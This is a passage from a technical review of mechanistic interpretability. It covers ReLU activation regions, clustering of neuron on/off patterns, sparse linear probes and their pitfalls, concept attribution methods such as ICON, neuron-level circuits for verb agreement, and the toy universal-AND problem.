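Within a region, each output of the network is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The boundaries of second-layer neurons are straight inside each first-layer region but can bend at its edges. In the small network from the previous section, neuron c is on when 0.5a − 0.2b is positive. Where a and b are both on, this sum equals 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂, but where only a is on, it equals 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂.

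Researchers can also divide a hidden layer's activations this way, using the neurons in later layers. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that typical networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, both before and after training. There are still too many to examine one at a time.

### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) suggested regions as an alternative to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, like the one a linear probe uses. Black, Sharkey and colleagues, who wrote the paper, point out that Nair and Hinton had described the regions of ReLU networks in 2010, and that Srivastava and colleagues had clustered the on/off patterns of a small digit classifier in 2015.

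Black and colleagues argued against relying only on directions because the scale of activations also matters. Doubling a layer's activations doesn't change their direction, but it can switch later neurons on or off, which changes how the network processes them. When the researchers scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. A direction may therefore have a stable meaning only within certain limits, and they hoped to use region boundaries to find those limits.

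Two regions that share a boundary differ in the state of one neuron, so the network treats inputs in them similarly unless that neuron has unusually large weights. Black and colleagues measured how far apart two patterns are by their Hamming distance, which is the number of neurons whose states differ. They made three predictions:

- A direction with several unrelated meanings passes through several groups of regions that have one meaning each.
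- Boundaries are denser between inputs with different meanings than between inputs with similar ones.
- When activations are scaled up or down, the predicted class changes where they cross many boundaries.

### Clusters of similar patterns

Black and colleagues looked for regions with a single meaning by clustering activations from the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2. They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters in data. For GPT-2 small, they used the activations of all 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer at six of the 1,024 tokens in each text, as Sharkey explained on the Alignment Forum. Most clusters seemed to have one meaning. Some InceptionV1 clusters corresponded to particular kinds of animals, and some clusters in GPT-2's later layers corresponded to DNA sequences or emotional states.

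They then reduced the activations to on/off patterns and clustered these by Hamming distance. Many clusters still made sense. One contained decimal points and another contained references to tables and figures. A cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for the patients in medical trials.

This works without the strengths of the activations because the pattern of on and off states contains much of the information about strength. Each neuron's state depends on whether one weighted sum is above zero, and thousands of these conditions together confine the activations to a small region.

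These results are weak evidence that a cluster would make a good detector. The group judged the clusters by inspection, which doesn't measure recall. They were also unsure about some labels, describing one cluster as "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)". Very small or repetitive clusters can also look coherent for uninteresting reasons. One listed cluster, from GPT-2's first layer, shows the same passage of dialogue three times.

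A commenter on the Alignment Forum made the more basic objection that similar inputs would be expected to produce similar activations, whatever role the regions play. Stronger evidence would be a direction that has mixed meanings overall but a different single meaning at different strengths of activation. La Rosa and colleagues later found something close to this for single neurons, some of which responded to different subjects in different ranges of activation.

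Black and colleagues' own comparison also favoured directions to some extent. They used a standard method, non-negative matrix factorisation, to find 64 directions in the fourth layer of GPT-2 small. If meaning depended heavily on the region, even these directions should have changed meaning from one region to another. Most appeared to keep a single meaning, and the group found similar directions in InceptionV1.

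### Boundaries and changes of meaning

For the second prediction, the group took pairs of images, counted the neurons whose states differed, and divided that count by the distance between the two sets of activations. They divided by distance because images of different classes are further apart and would have more boundaries between them for that reason alone.

In a trained InceptionV1, region boundaries were less dense between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but much too consistent to be due to chance, and it grew towards the output. There was no such difference in an untrained network. The group also moved step by step from one image's activations to another's. Boundaries were densest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed most, though the group describes this trend as relatively weak.

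Training therefore appears to affect where the boundaries lie. But a detector would need to use particular boundaries, and a small difference in average density doesn't show which ones separate one concept from another.

The third prediction was only partly right. When the group scaled activations down, the density of region boundaries peaked about halfway to zero. The same peak appeared for random activations, so it isn't specific to meaningful directions. When they scaled activations up, the predicted class often changed even though few neurons switched state.

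If a layer's activations are multiplied by s, the sum of a neuron in the next layer has the form sw + b, where w and b are fixed. This sum crosses zero at most once, so beyond some scale no neuron in that layer switches again. The predicted class can still change. For example, if two class scores within one region are 2s + 5 and 3s + 1, the first is higher when s is below 4 and the second is higher when s is above 4, though no neuron turns on or off. Similarly, in Dingliwal and colleagues' diabetes network, people with identical on/off patterns could receive different predictions.

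### Activation functions without sharp boundaries

Regions exist even when inactive neurons don't output exactly zero. The network in Jane Street's pictures uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.02. Leaky ReLU still consists of two straight pieces, so the network is linear within each region.

Smooth functions such as GELU and Swish have no straight pieces. For these, Black and colleagues refer to work by Balestriero and Baraniuk, who replace each on or off state with a probability. The neuron's output is then an average of what it would output when on and when off, weighted by that probability. If x is the neuron's weighted sum and p is the probability that it is on,

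output = p · x + (1 − p) · 0 = p · x.

This is GELU when p = Φ(x) and Swish when p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = −1, a GELU neuron counts as 16% on and a Swish neuron as 27% on. At x = 3, they count as 99.9% and 95% on.

The boundary is therefore a band in which the neuron is partly on. The on/off pattern describes the network well far from the band, but near it the network may treat two inputs with the same pattern quite differently, because p changes with x. GPT-2 uses GELU, so the patterns that Black and colleagues clustered describe it only approximately.

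Gated neurons are harder to fit into this scheme because fixing their on/off state doesn't leave one linear map. Even when the gate is almost fully on, the output is roughly the gate sum multiplied by the "in" sum, and a product of two weighted sums isn't linear. Attention causes a similar difficulty because it multiplies activations from different positions in the text. Black and colleagues listed this as an open question.

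### Objections and replies

Several readers on the Alignment Forum doubted that regions were needed. One pointed out that any ReLU network has them, even one with random weights. Their existence is therefore not evidence that they correspond to anything the network has learned. The density results partly answer this objection, because the difference between within-class and between-class density appeared only after training.

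The same reader argued that interpreting directions doesn't require the network to be linear. A researcher can find meaningful directions after an activation function is applied, then study how the network uses that function to turn one layer's directions into the next layer's. On this view, the on/off states are part of the computation but needn't be the units that carry meaning.

Another objection concerned transformers, which use layer normalisation to rescale activations before they enter each block. Rescaling leaves a direction unchanged but could move the activations into another region, so training may favour meaningful directions. Sharkey said this seemed reasonable but that the group had not thought about it much. He replied that a network can have both kinds of structure. For example, if every boundary passes through zero, rescaling never moves activations across one, and regions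 are effectively sets of directions. He also maintained that regions matter only for the network behaviour that a linear account can't explain.

Another commenter asked how regions could help separate concepts that occur together. Suppose a photograph shows a duck on a sunny day. If "duck" and "sunny" are directions, the photograph's activations can be a sum of the two, but those activations fall in a single region that covers everything in the photograph. The commenter suggested that sunny photographs might share the same on and off states in only some neurons, whatever else they show.

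Sharkey acknowledged that this was a major unsolved problem. He said the "one thing" a region means could itself be a combination of features, which clustering doesn't break into parts. He proposed looking for directions among the on/off patterns instead, but expected them to interact in ways that simple addition wouldn't capture. Black and colleagues had also said in their paper that they were unsure whether the benefits of using regions justified the added complexity.

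Later measurements show how specific complete patterns are. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recorded the on/off patterns of a small two-layer transformer, with 256 neurons in each MLP, on 220,738 samples. The first MLP produced 67,313 different patterns and the second produced 145,834. At least 70,930 of the second MLP's patterns must have occurred only once, because if more of them had repeated, the total would exceed the number of samples. A detector based on a pattern that occurred only once would have extremely low recall.

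Inputs that share a concept can fall in different regions even if each neuron responds to the concept very consistently. Suppose each of 256 neurons is in its usual state on 99% of inputs with the concept, and their exceptions are independent. Only about 8% of those inputs would match the usual state of all 256 neurons. If a pattern specified only 12 of the neurons, about 89% would match it.

### Later work on the density of regions

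*on polytopes*, a later LessWrong post, argues that the shape of an individual region is mostly noise. Straight segments can approximate a smooth curve such as sin(x) with their joints in many different places, so the exact length of one segment is not very informative about the curve. The average density of joints is more informative, because sharply curved parts need more joints.

According to the post, *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* found that region boundaries are dense around the training examples early in training, then become sparse there and dense near the border between classes. This fits the explanation above and agrees with Black and colleagues' results, but it doesn't give individual regions a meaning.

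The post also discusses a study in which a separate model used statistics about neurons' signs in a Llama language model to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. The post's author, who was unsure about some details of the method, thinks the statistics reflect how sharply the Llama model's output changes around an input. If so, they help detect toxicity without identifying any neurons that represent it.

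Sharkey has since worked on dividing up a network's parameters instead of its activations, an approach he describes in the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025).

### Keeping only the neurons that similar images share

Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, dealt with the problem of overly specific patterns by keeping only a few neurons. Their method starts from one image, the target, and needs no concept labels:

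1. Find the k training images whose on/off patterns have the smallest Hamming distance to the target's, counting the target itself as one of them. The threshold is zero, and the remaining images serve as negative examples.
2. Discard every neuron that isn't in the same state on all k images.
3. For each remaining neuron, compare how often it is on among the k images and among the negative examples. Keep the t neurons with the largest difference.

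Chang and colleagues call the states of these t neurons the principal configuration. All images that match it form a Relaxed Decision Region (RDR). In their experiments, values of k from 5 to 10 and of t from 9 to 15 worked well for a late layer. A larger t makes the region more specific.

The principal configuration, like a Prophecy rule, is a conjunction that can include off states. The method starts from a handful of images, as Clay and colleagues' detectors do, but it also uses negative examples. A neuron that is on for almost every image therefore scores low, even if it is on for all k similar images.

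Chang and colleagues prove that step 3 finds the best set for their objective, which rewards a large average Hamming distance between the configuration and the negative examples. That set may not have the fewest false alarms, because the objective doesn't depend on whether the neurons' false alarms overlap. Suppose each of three neurons rules out 90% of the negative examples. If they do so independently, only 0.1% of the negatives match all three, but if they all rule out the same ones, 10% do. The average distance is the same in both cases, because each neuron adds 0.9 to it.

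The shape of a concept's region also limits what a conjunction can detect. If all the chosen neurons are in the next layer, their states define a convex region of the current layer's activations. Such a conjunction can't exactly match a concept whose activations form two separate groups with other inputs between them. Tětková and colleagues tested how close classes come to being convex. They took pairs of inputs that a model assigned to the same class, computed ten evenly spaced points between their activations, and checked whether the model also assigned those points to that class. They found approximate convexity in models of images, sound, text and other data. This makes conjunctions more plausible as detectors, but it doesn't guarantee that a dozen existing neurons have boundaries in the right places.

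### Subclasses and causes of error

RDRs sometimes grouped images from different classes by a shared feature. One region contained pictures labelled "oboe", "stage" and "cocktail shaker", and Chang and colleagues interpreted the shared feature as people holding a stick. Another, from the 12th layer of the image classifier VGG19, contained several dog breeds and a picture of parallel bars, and the chosen neurons responded to legs. Regions in lower layers tended to group objects by shape, while those in higher layers matched the classes more closely. The method also separated flowers within a single class by how far they had opened.

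To investigate errors, the group used images of the correct class as the negative examples, so that the chosen neurons would show what distinguishes the misclassified image from its own class. The network had classified one French bulldog as a Saluki, a breed with long legs, and the chosen neurons highlighted the dog's legs. It also mistook a frying pan for an ear of corn. Annotators had independently described this image as a close-up of raw fries in a pan, which supports the explanation drawn from the neurons. These comparisons suggest causes, but establishing them would require changing the dog's legs in the picture, or switching off the chosen neurons, to see whether the network's answer changes.

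To test numerically whether RDRs group pets by breed, Chang and colleagues used networks trained only to tell cats from dogs. For each of 50 target images, they measured the purity (equivalent to precision) of its group, which is the share of images in the group that have the target's breed. The dataset has 37 breeds, so groups chosen at random would have a purity of about 3%.

The table also shows results for the nearest neighbours alone and for concept activation vectors (CAVs). A CAV is a direction found by fitting a linear classifier to examples of a concept, which here are the nearest neighbours. All methods selected groups of the same size.

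| Method | How neighbours were chosen | VGG19 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDR | On/off states | 35.1% | 40.8% | 34.6% |
| CAV | On/off states | 31.4% | 38.7% | 32.3% |
| Neighbours alone | On/off states | 30.3% | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| RDR | Angle between activations | 30.9% | 30.7% | 34.6% |
| CAV | Angle between activations | 26.1% | 28.3% | 27.4% |
| RDR | Euclidean distance | 24.1% | 25.2% | 30.3% |
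| CAV | Euclidean distance | 20.7% | 24.0% | 28.3% |

The on/off states helped find similar images. In VGG19, using them instead of Euclidean distance, which depends on the strengths of the activations, raised the purity of RDRs by 11 percentage points. Their advantage over the angle between activations was smaller, and they had none in MobileNetV2. In that network, groups made from the neighbours alone also had lower entropy than RDRs, meaning they were less mixed overall.

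Two other methods had purities of only 2% to 6%, but they produce broad regions. One of them is designed to cover as many images of a class as possible, so it is poorly suited to finding breeds.

RDRs had higher purity than CAVs in all nine comparisons, although some gaps were only one or two points. Even in the best result, about six in ten images in a group show a different breed from the target. The test doesn't measure recall, and it puts the linear method at a disadvantage. CAVs aren't meant to define regions, so Chang and colleagues had to adapt them by selecting the images whose activations point most nearly in the same direction. The classifier also learned from a few automatically chosen neighbours rather than from images labelled by breed. A probe fitted to many labelled examples could do considerably better.

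## Small sets of language-model neurons chosen by linear probes

Chang and colleagues gave their linear method only a few automatically chosen examples. A sparse probe learns from many labelled examples but can use only k neurons, so it allows a fairer comparison between a fitted readout and a small set of neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied sparse probes to seven Pythia language models from the research group EleutherAI. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and even the largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of the time. The probes covered more than 100 concepts in ten categories, including the language of a text, parts of speech, people's occupations and two-word phrases such as "social security".

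### Selecting the neurons and fitting the probe

Each probe reads the neurons of one MLP layer. If a₁ to aₖ are the activations of the k selected neurons, the probe computes

p = σ(b + w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Gurnee and colleagues fitted the weights w and the constant b by logistic regression, so p estimates the probability that the concept is present. They then measured F1 on examples they had not used for fitting.

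Choosing the neurons is harder than fitting the weights. A layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which can form about 1.4 billion sets of three. The group first compared each neuron's average activation with and without the concept, and kept the neurons with the largest differences. For small k, they then used an optimisation algorithm that can provably find the best set among the remaining neurons. For larger k, they fitted a probe to many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated this until k neurons were left.

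The first step evaluates neurons one at a time, so it can discard a neuron that is useful only in combination with others. For example, a neuron that responds only to cars can help a probe for cats by cancelling the false positives from a neuron that responds to both. But if few of the examples contain cars, the car neuron's average activation is almost the same with and without cats, and the first step may discard it.

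The negative examples also affect which concept the probe learns. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for politicians. If all the examples are people's names, the probe can't separate "politician" from "anything political". It can't separate "politician" from "person" if the negative examples are random words, because few random words name people.

### How F1 changes with the number of neurons

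The group lowered k from 256 to 1 to see how many neurons a probe needs to detect each concept. A small drop in F1 means that a single neuron carries most of the information the probe uses, while a steep drop means that the probe depends on several neurons together. For each model they took the best F1 from any layer, which slightly favours models with many layers.

Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but the trend varied by category. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons as models grew. Parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little, and for some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest these differences arise because a larger model can give a rarer concept its own neuron but can also split a broad concept between several neurons. For example,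 a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet.

For two-word phrases, one to five neurons usually had a clearly higher F1 than the others, though the 50 best neurons all scored well. Adding neurons to the probe also reduced its logistic loss, but only up to a certain number of neurons (k). Logistic loss depends on how much probability the probe gives the correct answer, so it can keep falling even when F1 has almost reached its maximum.

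A rise in F1 from k = 1 to k = 3 doesn't show how the three neurons work together. They might be polysemantic neurons that share a concept, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. They might also be neurons for three kinds of athlete that together cover the concept "athlete". Only one would then be active for each athlete, so a detector that required all three to be active would miss every athlete. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons for a person's sex, for whether the person is alive and for particular sports. A model could represent "living female soccer player" as a conjunction of three such neurons, each with its own clear meaning. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish the athlete case from the other two, but it can't distinguish those two from each other, because all three neurons are active in both.

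### A French neuron and three neurons for "social security"

One neuron was active almost only on French text. The group found it with a probe on activations averaged over whole passages. Such a probe could equally have picked out a neuron for French nouns, so they recorded the neuron's activation on every token and found that it responded to French in general. When they set the French neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has 12,000 neurons, the model's prediction error rose by 8% on French text and barely changed on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one such neuron raised the error on French text by only 0.2%.

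This neuron can mostly be interpreted on its own, though it also fires on French names in text in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues point out that no practical search could rule out very rare additional meanings.

Neurons in early layers were much harder to interpret. The group probed for 21 two-word phrases, using negative examples that contained only one of the two words. Many single neurons distinguished a phrase from its negative examples almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One that detected "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on part of a German word beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who inspected only those examples would not connect the neuron with mathematics.

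For "social security", the researchers added the activations of three neurons in one layer. Each neuron also responded to many other inputs, some more strongly than to "social security". The sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. This table uses invented numbers to show how that can happen.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
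| "social security" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Phrase A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Phrase B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Phrase C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Phrase D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No threshold on a single neuron isolates "social security", because each neuron is more strongly active on some other phrase. But a summed activation above 7 identifies the phrase without error, because the other phrases strongly activate only one neuron each. A person who inspected the neurons one at a time would label them A, B and C and miss that together they detect "social security".

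A conjunction that requires all three activations to be above 2 also works in the table, although a threshold of zero would wrongly include phrase D. The sum could exceed 7 with one neuron off if the other two were strongly active, but the near-perfect separation that Gurnee and colleagues found suggests that this rarely happened in their text.

Two-word phrases are especially easy for both rules because only one can end at a given token. Two phrases therefore never activate their neurons at the same position, so they can't jointly activate the set that belongs to a third phrase. But the phrases are rare, so even a tiny false-alarm rate would greatly lower precision.

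Individual neurons matter, even if they are hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best random weighted combinations of neurons, and the individual neurons had higher F1 scores. If a concept's information were spread evenly over the layer, the random combinations should have done equally well.

### Probes trained without the concept

A probe can have a high F1 without having found the intended concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. In the raw counts, fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. Section titles were so rare among the negative examples that they had little effect on the score.

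Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can score without learning the concept at all. They used ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Fit an ordinary probe to 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as horses.
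3. Fit a second probe that treats those 50 mistakes as its positive examples.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with horses and 100 without.

The second probe's training data contained no horses. Such probes averaged 74% accuracy across all 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the deliberately wrong probes kept more than three-quarters of the advantage over chance. The two probes' weights were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means that they point in the same direction). For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

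Some of this similarity follows from the design. The second probe learns from the first one's mistakes, so it will learn whatever the first probe responds to. The misclassified pictures may also contain real parts of the concept. For example, a picture of a donkey shows hooves and a mane, and a probe that detects these has learned something about horses. The 74% therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of the ordinary probe's success comes from backgrounds.

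Backgrounds did affect the probes, however. The ordinary probe for cars appeared to respond to roads and vegetation, and the probe for buildings often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps by detecting sky there. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted probes to the pixels that show the object, the car probe responded more to shiny metal and less to the road. The ordinary probes also had far more activations than training images, so they could fit the training data in many different ways.

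Moving activations along the probes' directions still affected the network's output. Moving them in the direction of the "dog" probe raised the predicted probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with mostly close to 50% for unrelated classes. The effect varied by layer, and several late layers showed no clear effect for dogs.

### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a probe that detects the right concept may read information that has no influence on the model's answer. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, fitted to two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They traced where each probe's score comes from using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

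For each text, the group traced one set of transcoder features that contributed to the probe's score and another that contributed to the model's next token. They then removed the features found only in the first set, only in the second, or in both, and recorded what changed. The table shows two of the four concepts.

| Model and concept | Original probe score | Score without probe-only features | Next token changed | Score without shared features | Next token changed |
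|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 36.5 | 38% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 2.9 | 67% |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% | 0.67 | 78% |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.08 | 17% |

In Gemma, removing the probe-only features cut the toxicity score by 60% without changing the next token in any text. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token in every text in these four cases but hardly affected the probe. Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms represent a concept and produce the output.

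The results support a weaker claim. Probe-only features are defined as those that did not appear to contribute to the next token, so removing them should have little effect on it. Removing the shared features often changed both the probe's score and the token, so part of what the probe reads does affect the output. Truthfulness is an exception to the pattern. In Gemma, removing its probe-only features changed the token in a quarter of the texts, and in Llama, removing them didn't change the probe's score. A concept that has no effect on the next word may still affect a later one.

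The traces also show what the probes respond to. The most informative feature for sentiment was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably responds to the type of text. Another feature appeared in the traces of 71 reasoning questions and no simple recall questions, but it fires on choices between two options, such as "formal or casual", so it reflects how the questions are worded. A probe that relies on such features can score well on one set of questions and fail on reasoning problems that are worded differently.

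### An audit that compares concepts with one another

A probe tests one concept at a time, so it can give credit to a concept that merely occurs together with another. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose a method that considers all the labelled concepts at once. ICON asks how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains once the others have been taken into account. It works in three steps:

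1. Find a weighted sum of concepts and a weighted sum of neurons that vary together as closely as possible. Subtract this shared pattern and look for the next one, until a new pair adds less than 1%.
2. For each pair, go through the concepts from the largest weight to the smallest, and credit each only with variation that the earlier ones did not explain.
3. Add up the credit for each concept, and report the variation that no concept explains.

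Rane and colleagues tested ICON on networks that classify pictures of skin lesions. They pasted an image of a microscope lens into some of the test pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer. One network was trained on pictures without the lens, so it could not have learned to use the lens as a sign of melanoma. As the lens became more common among the melanoma pictures, a linear probe assigned it up to 12% of the total importance of 18 concepts. ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers, however common the lens was. In a network whose training pictures included the lens, ICON's score for the lens rose to as much as 43% as the share of melanoma pictures containing it increased.

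The probe correctly detected information about the lens, which is visible in the pictures and was represented in early layers of both networks. But being able to read a concept from a network's activations doesn't show that the network relies on it for its answer.

The group also tested the methods on simulated images for which they knew how much each concept mattered. On a scale from 0 (exactly right) to 1 (completely wrong), ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers they studied, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best other method. When they raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the linear probe's scores for the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

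More direct evidence came from a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's predictions mainly to the person's sex, while the linear probe also gave weight to several health measures. When the group retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, which supports ICON's explanation.

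ICON avoids false credit by a convention that favours the stronger concept in each pair, so if a network uses two correlated concepts, the weaker one may get too little credit. The method also can't identify concepts that nobody labelled, though a large share of unexplained variation suggests that some may be missing. Because it divides up the variation of a whole layer, it doesn't produce a detector for any one concept.

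### Conjunctions can also detect a correlate

The same two objections apply to a set of co-active neurons. Suppose three neurons all respond to open water, and a test set has 100 photographs with boats, 90 of which show open water, and 100 without boats, 5 of which do. All three neurons fire together on those 95 photographs, so the set seems to detect boats well, with 95% precision and 90% recall. On a set of seaside photographs that all show open water, with a boat in one of every ten, its precision would be only 10%.

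Adding more neurons that respond to water doesn't help detect boats, because they mistakenly respond to the same pictures of water without boats. Clay and colleagues' method is particularly prone to this problem, since five pictures of boats will usually contain water too.

One advantage of a conjunction over a probe on thousands of activations is that it has few members, so if each has a clear meaning, a person can notice that they all respond to water. This check fails for neurons like those for "social security". It is more reliable to collect inputs on which the whole set fires although the concept is absent, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did for their probes, and see what these inputs share.

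A conjunction may also have no effect on the network's output, even if each of its neurons does separately. For example, if one neuron affects the choice of language and another affects verb tense, their conjunction may accurately detect French sentences in the past tense even if no later neuron depends on the combination. Only intervening on the neurons can show whether the combination matters.

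### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, chose neurons by their effect on the output instead of by their ability to predict a label. In their main test, Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with about 459,000 MLP neurons, has to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They used four types of phrase, including some with another noun between the subject and the verb. For each type, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural phrases and tested those neurons on 40 new pairs.

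To score a neuron, the group multiplied two numbers. One is the difference in its activation between the singular and plural versions of a phrase. The other is the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the neuron would change the model's preference for the right verb. In symbols, with v for the activation, x and x′ for the two phrases and m for the preference,

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v.

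A neuron needs both a large difference and a large gradient to score highly. Ordinary gradients can be misleading in a deep network because of its many nonlinear steps. The group's method, RelP, computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, with the attention weights, the scaling factors and part of each activation function fixed at their values for that phrase. The contributions in each layer then add up to the output. An older method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several intermediate activations. It took ten passes through the model, compared with one for RelP.

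The group ranked the neurons by score, kept the top ones and replaced all other activations with their averages. They measured success by

faithfulness = (m with the kept neurons − m with none) / (m of the full model − m with none).

A value of 1 means the kept neurons reproduce the model's full preference for the right verb. A second test replaces only the selected neurons with their averages. If the set includes everything important, the preference should disappear.

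About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. The same neuron at two positions in a phrase counts as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. With the older scoring method, somewhat fewer SAE features than neurons were needed. With RelP, about the same number of each was needed. Results for two Gemma models were similar. Part of the improvement over earlier work came from using activations inside the MLP block. When Arora and colleagues instead used the block's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions, they needed about 100 times as many units.

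This is good evidence that a small fraction of the neurons controls the choice of verb. It weakens one argument for SAEs, which require extra training and reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly. But the comparison used only short, highly regular phrases and particular collections of SAEs. A set of the most influential neurons will have a large effect whether or not people can interpret them. For example, one important neuron for verb agreement responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues say the sets are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

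Some neurons had clearer roles in a test on 50 questions about the capitals of US states. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers found 257 influential neurons in this example and chose 23 that had meaningful descriptions written by a language model. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Doing this changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions.

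### Do the neurons act as a sum or as a conjunction?

RelP divides the model's preference into a separate contribution from each neuron and selects the neurons with the largest contributions. It would do this even if the neurons had an effect only in combination, so its results can't show whether their effects simply add together. Keeping or removing the whole set can't show this either. Suppose two neurons together add 5 points to the right verb's score. If their effects add together, one might contribute 2 points and the other 3, so removing either lowers the score by only its own share. If both are necessary, removing either one lowers the score by all 5 points. Removing both lowers it by 5 points in each case.

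The single "say a capital" neuron is consistent with both a conjunction and a sum, because a conjunction fails when any member is off, and one large enough term in a sum can also change the answer. The neuron's description applies to its negative activations, so a rule that requires activations above zero would count it as off when the description applies.

A sum is still the more plausible description of the whole set. An MLP layer adds up its neurons' outputs, each scaled by the neuron's activation. A strict conjunction of 200 neurons would also fail if even one were inactive. Smaller conjunctions could exist within the sum, since a later neuron may respond only when several contributions together are large enough. Finding them would require removing neurons one at a time and in pairs.

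### Inspection, conjunctions and probes compared

The results in this table come from different networks and tests, so the accuracy figures don't rank the methods.

| | Inspecting single neurons | Conjunction | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | None to propose a meaning, but labelled or generated inputs to test it | As few as five images of the object (Clay and colleagues), with more to measure false alarms | 50 images with the concept and 50 without (Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues) |
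| Accuracy | The best single skyscraper neuron at a threshold of zero, by false alarms, fired on 94.4% of skyscraper images and 51.6% of others (Dalal and colleagues) | Four skyscraper neurons fired together on 80.6% and 13.1% | 81% on balanced tests of 148 image concepts; a sum of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly (Gurnee and colleagues) |
| Readability | Good for the French neuron, poor for early-layer phrase neurons | Good if each member has a clear meaning, but the set may detect a correlate | Weights can mix the object with its background; a sparse probe at least names a few neurons |
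| Causal support | Removing the French neuron raised the error on French text by 8% in the smallest model | Solvers proved that some on/off rules imply the network's output (Gopinath and colleagues); the verb-agreement neurons affect the output, but probably as a sum | Mixed: moving along the "dog" direction often raised dog predictions, but removing probe-only features for toxicity left the next token unchanged |

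## Toy networks trained to compute the AND of their inputs

In a toy network, researchers choose both the inputs and the correct outputs, so they can check exactly how a set of neurons stores a conjunction. In a language model, it is hard to tell whether the neurons that compute verb agreement work as a sum or as a conjunction, because nobody knows in advance how the model computes it. A common task for toy networks is to compute the AND of every pair of inputs with fewer neurons than pairs.

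### The universal-AND problem

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls the task of computing the AND of every pair of inputs the universal-AND problem. A layer of neurons receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, with at most s of them equal to 1 at the same time. For each pair, some weighted sum of the neurons' activations, called a readout, must differ from the pair's AND by less than a small error ε. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs. A layer that computes more ANDs than it has neurons performs computation in superposition, whereas ordinary superposition only stores concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

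The readout has to be close to 1 when both inputs are on and close to 0 otherwise. This is more than a detector needs, since the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 detects the pair from the inputs alone. No weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant can produce such a readout. Its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it can't be near 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) without also being near 0 at (1, 1). The layer therefore needs a nonlinear step.

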